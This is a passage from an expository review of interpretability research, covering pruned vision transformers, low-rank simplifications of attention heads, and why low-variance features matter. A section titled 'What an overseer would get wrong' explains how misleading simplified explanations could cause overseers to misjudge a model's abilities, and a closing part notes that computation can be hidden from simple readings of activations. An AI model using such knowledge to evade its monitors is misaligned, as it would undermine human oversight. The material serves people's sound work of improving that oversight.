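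The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions. The researchers studied how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" in a well-known software license that lists the rights to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The cross-layer version suggested that the model had memorized the text. The other version included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active in an invented license, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". This suggests that the model uses some general knowledge of grammar, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the memorization explanation could be correct. Their toy network is also an easy case for a lookup table because it has only 16 possible inputs.

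One proposal is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. Another is to limit how many layers it can reach. A commenter who had tried the first idea on another model saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Researchers can also check a circuit by blocking the signals between two layers that the circuit shows as a single step. If the model then fails, the circuit is probably missing a step.

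## Pruned vision transformers

Training a model with sparse weights from the start takes a lot of compute. Pruning a finished model takes less. It sets the least important weights to zero, and some further training usually recovers most of the lost accuracy. Engineers already prune image models to save memory and energy. If sparse weights make a network easier to understand, pruning would also be a way to produce understandable models.

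### Earlier studies of pruned image models

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered whether pruning would remove clutter, squeeze concepts together or make no difference. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights from ResNet-50 and retrained it almost from the beginning each time. They then counted the units that matched a labeled concept, as Bau and colleagues had done in their rotation test. Pruning never raised the count, which stayed about the same until only 17% of the weights remained and then fell along with accuracy.

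In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) measured interpretability with the score from Zimmermann and colleagues' automated version of the two-image choice task. Across pruned versions of GoogLeNet, the score had a correlation of only 0.09 with the share of weights removed. Networks that were pruned but not retrained still scored well, even though their classifications were close to random. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that people might easily understand a network of color detectors that is useless for telling animals apart.

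In *Less Is More* (2023), Merkle, Weber and colleagues pruned the convolutional layers of VGG-16, made Grad-CAM maps, and showed online workers only the 10% of each image that the map ranked highest. Workers named the object correctly 85.8% of the time for the unpruned network, 86.4% when half the weights remained, and 81% to 82% when a quarter or fewer remained. The gain at half the weights is only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500, which could easily be chance, although Merkle and colleagues call this point a sweet spot. The drop at a quarter or fewer is more convincing. When other workers compared the heatmaps directly, their average preference between any two versions was less than 0.03 on a scale from −2 to 2.

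Naming an object from the visible pixels also shows only that the map highlights something recognizable. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure that didn't involve people: how much of each map fell on the labeled object. Mild pruning improved this overlap in two ResNets but not in the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Nguyen and colleagues had already found that such overlap poorly predicts whether a map helps people.

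### A dense model with the same extra training

Pruned networks usually get extra training that the original does not, and this training could change their internals as much as the pruning does. Zhang (2026) controlled for this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* by finetuning a dense model in the same way without pruning it. The study's evaluation, IMPACT, compares models at five levels: weights, neurons, sparse autoencoder features, circuits and attribution maps. IMPACT involves no human participants, so it tests whether pruning makes a model simpler by these measures, not whether people understand it better.

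The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Zhang mostly used a pruning method called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. After pruning, Zhang trained the model for two more epochs (passes through the training data), either on the correct labels or on the original model's predictions. The table shows results for the models trained on the correct labels.

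| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well neurons separate classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Entropy of neurons over classes | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| How well SAE features separate classes | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

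Only the modularity gap clearly improved. To compute it, Zhang treated each MLP block as a network of nodes, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. An algorithm divided the nodes into 12 modules. Zhang calculated the share of each module's connection strength that led to other modules, then added up the 12 shares. The gap is how far this total falls below the average total for randomly shuffled weights.

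Dividing the gap by 12 shows that, in the dense model, the share leading out of an average module was about 2 percentage points lower than in shuffled weights. The difference grew to 4.5 points after 70% pruning and 8.6 after 90%. Finetuning alone had no effect, so pruning made the weights more modular. Much of the increase came from which connections survived. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the undivided gap was just 0.33 at 70% and 0.48 at 90%.

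### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

Modular weights could mean that each decision depends on a smaller part of the model. Zhang tested this by extracting circuits for 100 classes, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to its class. The model has 74,160 nodes, including neurons, parts of attention heads and the values that each layer reads and writes.

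Pruning reduced the number of weights in the circuits only because it reduced the number in the whole model. An average circuit contained 22.8% of the dense model's weights, 24.2% of those left after 70% pruning, and about 25% of those left after 90% pruning, so its share rose slightly. For every 1,000 weights in the dense model, that is 228, about 73 and about 25 weights. The pruned models' circuits therefore had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's.

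Pruned circuits look simpler than dense ones when we count connections, but more complex when we count nodes. For example, suppose a dense circuit has 10 neurons that each read from the same 10 channels, giving 20 nodes and 100 connections. A pruned circuit has 12 neurons and 10 channels, but keeps only 30% of the 120 possible connections. It has 36 connections, about a third as many as the dense circuit, but 22 nodes rather than 20. Someone studying the pruned circuit would have fewer connections to trace but more parts to identify.

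At equal fidelity, the circuits of the four main pruned models contained a slightly larger share of the model's nodes than the dense model's circuits did, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. These differences were statistically significant, and no more than 35 of the 100 classes had a smaller circuit after pruning. Pruning also did not make the classes' circuits more separate. In the dense model, 2.7% of nodes belonged to the circuits of at least 90% of the classes, and this share was slightly higher in every pruned model.

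None of these circuits is small enough to read. Even the dense ones averaged about 11,000 nodes, and the 90%-pruned ones had roughly 2 million weights. In a test on 20 classes, a stronger size penalty halved the size of the dense circuits, but the pruned ones were still larger.

### Making the circuits comparable

A difference of less than one percentage point could easily come from the way Zhang extracted the circuits, so the controls matter. In one control, Zhang trained each circuit to match the model's decisions instead of the correct labels. With labels, the search can create a rule that the model does not use, as Drori had found with nonsensical pronouns. Zhang confirmed this by searching for circuits that assigned images of one class to an unrelated class. The search found circuits in the dense model that did this with 93% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the nodes.

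Another control dealt with normalization, which Drori had shown can amplify the weak signal left in a small circuit. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the activations in the circuit and $s_{\text{full}}$ is the standard deviation in the full model on the same image, Zhang divided by

$$\max(s_{\text{full}}, s)$$

If the full model's value is 10 and the circuit's value is 2, this clamp divides by 10, so a weak signal stays weak. If the circuit's value is 30 instead, the clamp divides by 30, which prevents the activations from becoming huge. Zhang had tried always using the full model's value, but some circuits collapsed to zero nodes.

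The clamp affects the result because dense circuits relied on the amplification more than pruned ones did. Ordinary normalization therefore makes dense circuits look smaller than they should, but it also damages their fidelity, and the comparison has to account for both effects. In a test on 20 classes without the clamp, circuits from pruned models were 0.2 and 2.3 points smaller than dense circuits of equal fidelity, but neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

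The remaining control was to compare circuits of equal fidelity, using a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which the circuit and model agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a heavily pruned model recognizes the class in only 30 of 100 images. A useless circuit that always answers "no" agrees with the model 70% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Using raw agreement would have made the circuits of one 90%-pruned model look smaller than dense-model circuits.

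The order of the training images also affected the difference in circuit size. When the search processed all the images of a class first, that model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense ones. With shuffled images, the difference on the same 20 classes was 1.5 points, so the arbitrary choice of order had a bigger effect than pruning did.

### What finetuning changed

Zhang measured how well a neuron's activation separates images of a class from other images, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1. Finetuning the dense model without pruning lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.773, while the 70%-pruned model scored 0.791. Pruning therefore seems to have raised the score slightly, though comparing the pruned model only with the original would suggest that pruning made neurons less specific. In DeiT-B, an earlier model of the same family, pruning lowered the score slightly.

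The dense model's average entropy over classes was 3.23, equivalent to an even spread over about 25 classes. That number rose to about 30 with finetuning, with or without 70% pruning, and to about 45 with 90% pruning, so heavy pruning made the neurons less selective by this measure.

After finetuning, the autoencoder features had lower entropy, meaning they responded to fewer classes, but they separated classes less well. A feature that fires on 5% of zebra images and nothing else shows how this can happen. Its entropy is 0, but it misses 95% of zebra images, so its separation score is only $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$, barely better than chance. Low entropy can therefore reflect gaps like those absorption causes in language models.

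Finetuning lowered the entropy, and pruning to 70% then raised it and made class separation slightly worse. Entropy was still lower than in the original model, so comparing only the pruned and original models could wrongly credit pruning for the drop. These results are less certain than those for neurons. The autoencoders reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately, so some of the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

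### Better scores from a more fragile model

Pruning also seemed to improve attribution maps, as measured by the deletion score. This score, like the faithfulness score that Colin and colleagues used, depends on how fast the model's confidence falls as pixels are removed, and lower is normally better. But a fragile model loses confidence whichever pixels are removed, so Zhang also removed pixels in random order.

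| Model | Map's order | Random order | Advantage of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Dense, finetuned | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| 70% pruned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

The 90%-pruned model has by far the best deletion score, but its maps are hardly better than a random ordering. Zhang found the same fragility when replacing a random tenth of each model's nodes with their average values. The dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned model about half and the 90%-pruned model almost none.

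Zhang also checked whether the classes whose circuits changed most in size showed the largest changes in their neurons, features or maps. None of the correlations exceeded 0.15, so a change at one level did little to predict changes at the others.

### Putting the weights back

If the extracted circuits were arbitrary, we could learn little about the model from the failure to find smaller ones. To test this, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without finetuning, then restored only those inside one class's dense circuit. The restored weights were less than 4% of the weights in the model's main layers, but restoring them undid 93% of the damage to that class, measured by the log-probability of the correct answer. For example, the model's accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after the weights were restored.

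Restoring weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42% of the damage. In a stricter comparison, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights from inside and outside the circuit, taken from the same layers and with similar pruning scores. Those inside undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for those outside. The circuits therefore contain what the model needs for each class, but this is not evidence that a person could explain how they work. Zhang ran this test only on circuits from dense models.

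Circuit size was somewhat useful for predicting harm from pruning. Classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy when Zhang pruned 90% of the weights, even after accounting for the model's original accuracy and several other known risk factors.

### Why sparse training could still help

These results are compatible with the 16-fold reduction in circuit edges that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse language models. Their models became sparse during training, so they could learn calculations that fit the few connections available. Zhang removed weights from models that had already learned their calculations through dense training, then trained them for only two more epochs. Zhang proposes this difference in training as the explanation but did not test it.

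Other work suggests that sparsity can help after training if the method creates new units or lets the model reorganize. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* trains finished language models further, with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens. The circuits for several tasks then needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction is again larger when measured in connections, but here the number of heads fell too. However, the researchers compared these models with the originals, not with models given the same extra training without the penalty.

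Yan and colleagues created new units instead. In models including GPT-2 and Qwen, circuits made from their sparse factors needed both fewer units and fewer connections than circuits made from transcoder features. Non-sparse factors that reproduced the original weights exactly did not give the same advantage, so sparsity contributed to the result.

The tasks also differ. Choosing between two kinds of quotation mark takes far less computation than recognizing an alligator, so a vision transformer might need large circuits to recognize its classes however it was trained. Training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights, as Zhang suggests, would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the task.

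## Attention reduced to a few dimensions

Researchers can study a few directions in a network's activations instead of pruning the network. An attention head may work with vectors of 64 or 128 numbers, which is too many to plot, but a diagram can show two or three directions. If those directions account for most of the variation, the diagram seems to show most of what the head is doing.

### Singular value decomposition

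Researchers usually choose the directions by singular value decomposition (SVD). They put the vectors in a table, one per row. SVD finds the direction that accounts for as much of the rows' total squared length as possible, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The square of each singular value is the amount its direction accounts for. If the columns of $V_k$ are the top *k* directions, then

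$$\tilde{x} = V_k V_k^\top x$$

keeps the part of *x* that lies along them and discards the rest. If the researchers subtract averages first, the method is the same as principal component analysis.

SVD measures how much the data vary along each direction, not how the network uses that variation. For example, the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a participation ratio of 1.02, which means they have practically one dimension by that statistic. The top direction accounts for 400 of the total sum of squares of 404, or 99%. But if the network's decision depends on the sign of the second number, projecting onto the top direction erases everything the decision needs.

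In a transformer, each attention head turns every token into a query and a key. The score between two tokens is

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns a token's scores into attention weights. To simplify a head, researchers project the queries and keys onto a few directions before computing the scores.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied attention heads in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that pick out the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variance in a head's queries and keys, and the heads worked as well with those three as with all of them. The directions seemed to represent an item's place in a list. But when the researchers relabeled the answers with random letters, such as O, E, B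 and P instead of A, B, C and D, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what they represented was specific to the usual labels.

### A model that matches brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of failure in models small enough to examine closely. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer and vectors of 32 numbers, on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket, and the researchers scored only the predictions for closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening bracket.

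The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The next bracket to close is the most recent one opened at the current depth. After "( [ { < >", for example, the depth is 3, and the next bracket to close is "{". The trained models seemed to use this rule. The first layer estimated the depth at each position, and the second used it to find the matching bracket.

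The researchers tested the models on three kinds of new sequence:

- **Seen structures** repeat a pattern of opening and closing from the training data with different bracket types. If "( ) [ ]" is in the training data, "{ }" has a seen structure.
- **Unseen structures** have a new pattern but stay within 10 levels.
- **Greater depth** means sequences nested up to 20 levels.

The original models were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate at greater depth.

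To build the simplified version, Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences, applied SVD to all of them together, and projected onto the top *k* directions. Everything else in the model stayed the same. They then measured how well the two versions agreed. One measure was the share of cases in which both made the same prediction. The other was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention patterns *P* and *Q*, which we can write in terms of entropy:

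$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

It is 0 when the patterns are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, when they have no tokens in common.

### Four dimensions out of 32

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of seen structures. On unseen structures it often disagreed with the original, which still handled them almost perfectly. Agreement was also worse at greater depth. Replacing each key and query with the center of its nearest cluster, instead of using SVD, produced the same kind of gap.

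The seen structures were an unusually easy test. Ten brackets can form only 42 structures, so a large training set can cover them all, but 30 brackets can form about 9.7 million within the depth limit. Sequences with seen structures therefore had at most 30 tokens. Friedman and colleagues also tested new sequences drawn in the same way as the training data. Almost all of these had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. The simplified model therefore failed on ordinary new samples, and its near-perfect agreement held only on a short, repetitive subset. Length may explain part of the gap, though the simplified model also made errors on unseen structures of no more than 32 tokens.

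### What the projection dropped

The top directions did contain meaningful information. When Friedman and colleagues plotted them, the keys and queries were arranged by depth, with later positions farther from the center. Another direction showed whether the depth was odd or even, which is useful for matching brackets because a closing bracket and its partner always have an even number of positions between them.

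The projection lost precision about depth. On unseen structures, the simplified head tended to look too far back, and it was usually off by an even number of positions. In "( [ { < >", a head that confuses depth 3 with depth 1 may attend to "(" instead of "{" and close the wrong bracket. If brackets never nest more than two levels deep, knowing whether the depth is odd or even is enough to match them, so an explanation based on that alone would look correct.

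At shallow depths, the eight-dimensional model made the same kinds of mistakes as the original, but at depths 11 and 12 it also failed in cases where the original succeeded. The researchers suspect that the original uses additional directions for deep nesting, which SVD would have dropped because the sequences used to fit it never went beyond 10 levels. Adding deeper sequences might help, but a feature that matters could still fall outside the top directions if it accounts for little variance.

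### A simplification that worked too well

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that didn't depend on any data. They gave all of the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring token, which is called one-hot attention and has zero entropy. The simplified model matched the original closely on both seen and unseen structures. At greater depth it diverged again, but this time it was slightly more accurate than the original.

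The improvement came mainly at the deepest levels, where the original often gave the correct bracket the most attention but spread too much over the others. Suppose the correct bracket gets 0.4 of the attention and three brackets of the same wrong type get 0.2 each. The wrong type then gets 0.6 in total, so the model may choose it. One-hot attention ignores those three brackets and gets the answer right.

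An explanation can therefore be faithful on one kind of new input but not on another. Someone who had tested one-hot attention only on unseen structures would have had good reason to trust it.

### Unseen programming languages

To try a more realistic task, the researchers trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three levels. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only cases the original model got right. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. It was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code often contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

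The gap was largest when the model had to close a bracket or repeat a word from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. In one notable case, with a head reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model kept its prediction on repeated words 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% in the other languages. This seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next. Its 75% result on familiar inputs was already poor enough to be some warning of the problem, whereas the bracket model's results on familiar inputs showed no sign of one.

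In a task of turning instructions into commands, Friedman and colleagues found no gap when the test used a familiar verb in new combinations, and a small one when the outputs were longer. All of these models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

### What an overseer would get wrong

An overseer might find that the four-dimensional model agrees with the original on familiar structures and use it to predict what the original will do on new ones. The four-dimensional model fails on new structures, so the overseer would wrongly conclude that the original had learned a shortcut that works only on familiar patterns, when it had learned a much more general rule. With brackets, this mistake would lead to little more than unnecessary retraining. If the ability were one the overseer hoped the model lacked, such as finding security flaws in unfamiliar code,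 the same mistake could lead them to release a dangerous model.

An overseer who relied on one-hot attention would make the opposite mistake. In this explanation, the head finds the matching bracket and copies its type, which should work at any depth as long as the head finds it. The overseer might then approve the model for deeply nested inputs, where it fails about a quarter of the time. The overestimate was small in this experiment because one-hot attention improved accuracy only slightly. But the explanation would also hide the cause of some failures, which often came from too much attention to the wrong brackets rather than from failing to find the right one.

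### Directions that held up

Low-rank analysis has also produced some of the most detailed explanations of language models. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama-3-8B infers a rule such as "add 3" from examples like "5 → 8" and "20 → 23". It traced most of this ability to three of the model's 1,024 attention heads. In each head, six directions captured 97% of the variance between rules. Four of them tracked the last digit of the number to add, and two tracked its approximate size.

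The researchers then gave the model a problem without examples and inserted the heads' average output for a rule. The model answered correctly 79% of the time with the full output and 76% with only the six directions per head. When they removed the rule information from those three heads in ordinary prompts, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to other sets of three heads usually had almost no effect. However, they found the six directions using all 30 rules, so they did not test the projection on any rule it had not been fitted to.

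More recently, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to keep track of the line's length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations at each line length from 1 to 150 characters. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions held 95% of the variance between them.

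Removing the top directions did much more harm when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't. The researchers also took a line of 42 characters and replaced its position on the curve with the position for other lengths. Changing only the six directions changed whether the model broke the line. They found attention heads that compare the current length with the width of earlier lines. A head's query and key weights rotate the two curves so that they line up when the current line is almost full.

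This account also led to a successful prediction about unusual inputs. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a much weaker effect. This experiment tests their account of the heads more than the exact number of dimensions, but an overseer would want to know about this sort of failure in advance.

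Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, applied SVD directly to the relationship between queries and keys. They studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that find the items in a list belonging to a category, such as fruits. They averaged the product of query and key for items in the category, did the same for items outside it, and took the difference:

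$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

For each of five categories, this difference had only one important direction. Swapping two items' coordinates along these five directions moved attention from one item to the other, while swapping them along five random directions moved much less. Some attention did not move, so the five directions explained only part of it.

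These three studies chose directions by looking for variation linked to something specific, such as the number to add, the length of a line or an item's category, whereas Friedman and colleagues took the directions with the most variation of any kind. The targeted method makes the directions easier to interpret, but researchers have to know what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress until they used sparse features to identify which quantities the model was tracking.

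### Testing the directions on new inputs

Intervention tests alone are not enough to tell the successful explanations from the failed ones. Friedman and colleagues' projection was an intervention, and it passed on seen structures. Swapping coordinates is an even weaker test, because it leaves everything outside the chosen directions unchanged. Swapping the coordinate along the direction for odd and even depth would probably change the bracket model's attention too, although that direction is far from a complete explanation.

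A better test is to choose the directions using one set of inputs, keep them fixed, and intervene on inputs that differ in ways the overseer cares about. Keeping only those directions should preserve the original model's behavior, including its mistakes. Removing or swapping them should change that behavior far more than doing the same to random directions. The four-dimensional bracket model fails the first part of this test. Chinchilla's heads pass that part with the usual letters but not with random ones, much as the pruned circuits gave wrong answers on new sentences. None of the three successes comes with results from the whole test. Lee and colleagues came close to running it in another experiment, on heads that track which object is in which box. They fitted directions for the order of the boxes and swapped them in prompts that asked about new objects. This moved some of the attention.

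Directions that pass such tests can help predict when a model will fail. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used directions that interventions had linked to a step in a model's reasoning. One task was to decide whether an item's price fell within a range. The familiar prompts gave prices in dollars, while some of the new ones used a lira sign. The researchers copied the activity along these directions from a new prompt into familiar prompts. If the model then gave the same answer as it had on the new prompt, they predicted that this answer was correct, because the model seemed to be using its usual method.

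On familiar inputs, this method did about as well as the model's own confidence or slightly better. On new inputs, it clearly did better than existing methods, including ones that used internal activations without checking their causal role. Across the five tasks, it raised the average AUC, which measures how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, by 13.84%. But Huang and colleagues started from mechanisms that earlier researchers had already worked out, so an overseer can't use the method to detect a mechanism nobody has found.

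## Features that take up little variance

Friedman and colleagues' bracket model depended on information missing from its highest-variance directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) suggests this could happen because a network can compute two features equally well even when one takes up much more of its activity than the other. If processing difficult inputs depends on features with little variance, a projection onto the top few directions will lose those features first.

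### An easy feature and a hard one

The researchers trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a list of random zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a particular digit was 1. The hard question was whether four other digits added up to an odd number, which nobody can tell from any three of them. The networks eventually answered both questions perfectly on new lists.

The researchers measured how much of the activation variance in the last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons, they could predict from the answer to each question. A later paper on the same experiments, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports shares of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

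A plot of the top two principal components shows two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question. Each cluster mixes both answers to the hard question, so someone who saw only this plot would think the network was doing something very simple. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard question stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Removing the top components harmed the easy feature first.

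Adding more easy questions made the hard feature even less visible. It appeared in the third component with one easy feature and in the sixth with four.

Lampinen and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the network uses each feature, which predicting activations from the feature can't prove. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the expected activations with the feature present and with it absent. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference reversed the network's answer to the question about that feature on every test list. It didn't change the answers to the other question, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. A smaller change was enough to reverse the answers about the hard feature, because the activations for "odd" and "even" were closer together.

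### Nearly one dimension, but both needed

Suppose a layer has two active directions, with 90% of the variance along the first and 10% along the second. Using covariance eigenvalues, the effective rank is

$$\exp\big(-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1)\big) \approx 1.38$$

which suggests that the layer has little more than one dimension. But variance is a squared quantity, so typical activity along the first direction is only three times as large as along the second. If the next layer's weights on the second direction are three times as large, both directions affect its output equally. Effective rank takes no account of those weights. Roy and Vetterli's original formula uses the singular values, which are in a ratio of 3 to 1, and gives 1.75. That is closer to two, but it ignores the next layer as well.

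Low variance isn't a sign of importance either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect its answers. The rest of the activity in that layer is irrelevant to the network's behavior, and a researcher who studied every direction equally, regardless of variance, would spend most of their time on it.

### What determines a feature's share

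The order in which a network learns its features affects how much variance each one takes up. The networks normally learned the easy feature first. Training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance, but the easy feature still took up more.

The number of ways to compute a feature also affects how much variance it takes up. A network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking that at least one is and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". These methods produce different patterns in the activations, and the final answer alone doesn't account for all of them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted all the variance they could predict from the hard feature's inputs. A large gap between the two features remained when the networks had learned them together, but it disappeared when they had learned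 the hard one first.

Features that were present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Some of this is arithmetic, since a yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at half. The researchers also trained transformers to answer several questions about a sequence of letters, one after another. The features that a model reported earlier generally took up more variance just before the output. The researchers had shuffled the order of the questions across 128 data sets, so the difference wasn't due to the earlier questions being easier.

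These patterns have exceptions. In image models that identified an object's color, texture and shape, color was the easiest to learn. Color took up the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape took up the most in ResNets. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each picture, color and texture took up more variance than shape in the ResNets. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could also give the hard feature a slight advantage in the small networks, depending on the training algorithm. So no single general rule could correct for the bias.

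The hard features were also sparser. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read each feature from the hidden layer, the classifier relied on fewer neurons for the hard ones. A researcher searching the hidden layer for features concentrated in a few neurons might therefore find the hard features, while one searching for the directions with the most variance would miss them, even though both are looking for compact structure.

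### Larger models

The small networks were trained on artificial tasks, so the gap may be different in larger models. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues on ResNets trained on ordinary photographs. Simpler features tended to matter more to those networks' decisions, although complex ones still contributed. If simple features also take up more variance in such networks, variance could be a rough guide to their importance.

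In language models, however, the directions with little variance can together matter a great deal. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) projected the activations in six of GPT-2's twelve blocks onto the directions with the most variance. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
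| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Salfati found that discarding the last 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity. That 0.1% covers 512 of the 768 directions, so the result doesn't show that any one of them is important. Salfati also doesn't report what happens when the same number of directions is kept but chosen another way.

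Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of this concentration to a few extremely large activations. These occur in a few dimensions and mainly on certain tokens, often the first in a text, and can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. A single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

In GPT-2, one direction accounted for 97% of the variance. Even if the other 767 directions split the remaining 3% equally, the effective rank computed from covariance eigenvalues would be only 1.40. The original formula would give about 390 for the same layer. An effective rank near 1 may therefore reflect only a model's massive activations, not the number of features it uses to process the text.

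The same direction can make a sparse autoencoder look better than it is. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The dominant direction also distorted the search for important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text without each one, then retrained the autoencoders from different random starts. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

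This happens because many different sets of features can add up to the dominant direction. Each feature in a set also points partly in other directions, and these parts cancel out until a feature is removed. In the four models Delisle and Tan tested, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage. When they set that direction aside before training and added it back afterward, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.

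*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar case in which researchers split a single concept's direction into two parts. The part with less variance had the larger effect on the task they tested.

### Computing with hidden information

In the small networks, a researcher who knew about the hard feature could find it with a simple linear method. The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues also considers homomorphic encryption, a case where that would fail. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it.

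A simple version works for addition. Someone can hide the numbers 3 and 5 by adding secret random digits, say 4 and 9, and keeping only the last digit of each result, which gives 7 and 4. A computer that doesn't know the secret digits can add 7 and 4 and keep the last digit, 1. The owner of the secrets then subtracts 4 and 9 from 1, which gives −12, and adds 20 to return to a single digit, 8, which is the sum of 3 and 5. Someone who saw only 7, 4 and 1 would learn nothing about the original numbers or their sum. Full homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation made of additions and multiplications, and keeps every intermediate step encrypted.

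A system can therefore compute reliably with information that no simple reading of its activity reveals. Neither the top principal components nor the effective rank would show what the system was doing. This proves only that such a system is possible, and Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that neural networks learn to encrypt their activations.

They also give reasons to expect real networks to be less extreme. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, so pressure to compute efficiently may favor simpler representations. Different networks often represent things in similar ways, and so do networks and brains. Task requirements, limits on efficient computation and limits on what training can find may all push them toward the same solutions.

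But a less reassuring explanation for the similarity is that the systems share only their easy features. When Lampinen and colleagues compared activations across their small networks, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to those trained on the easy question alone. It looked very different from those trained on the hard question alone, although it could answer that question too.

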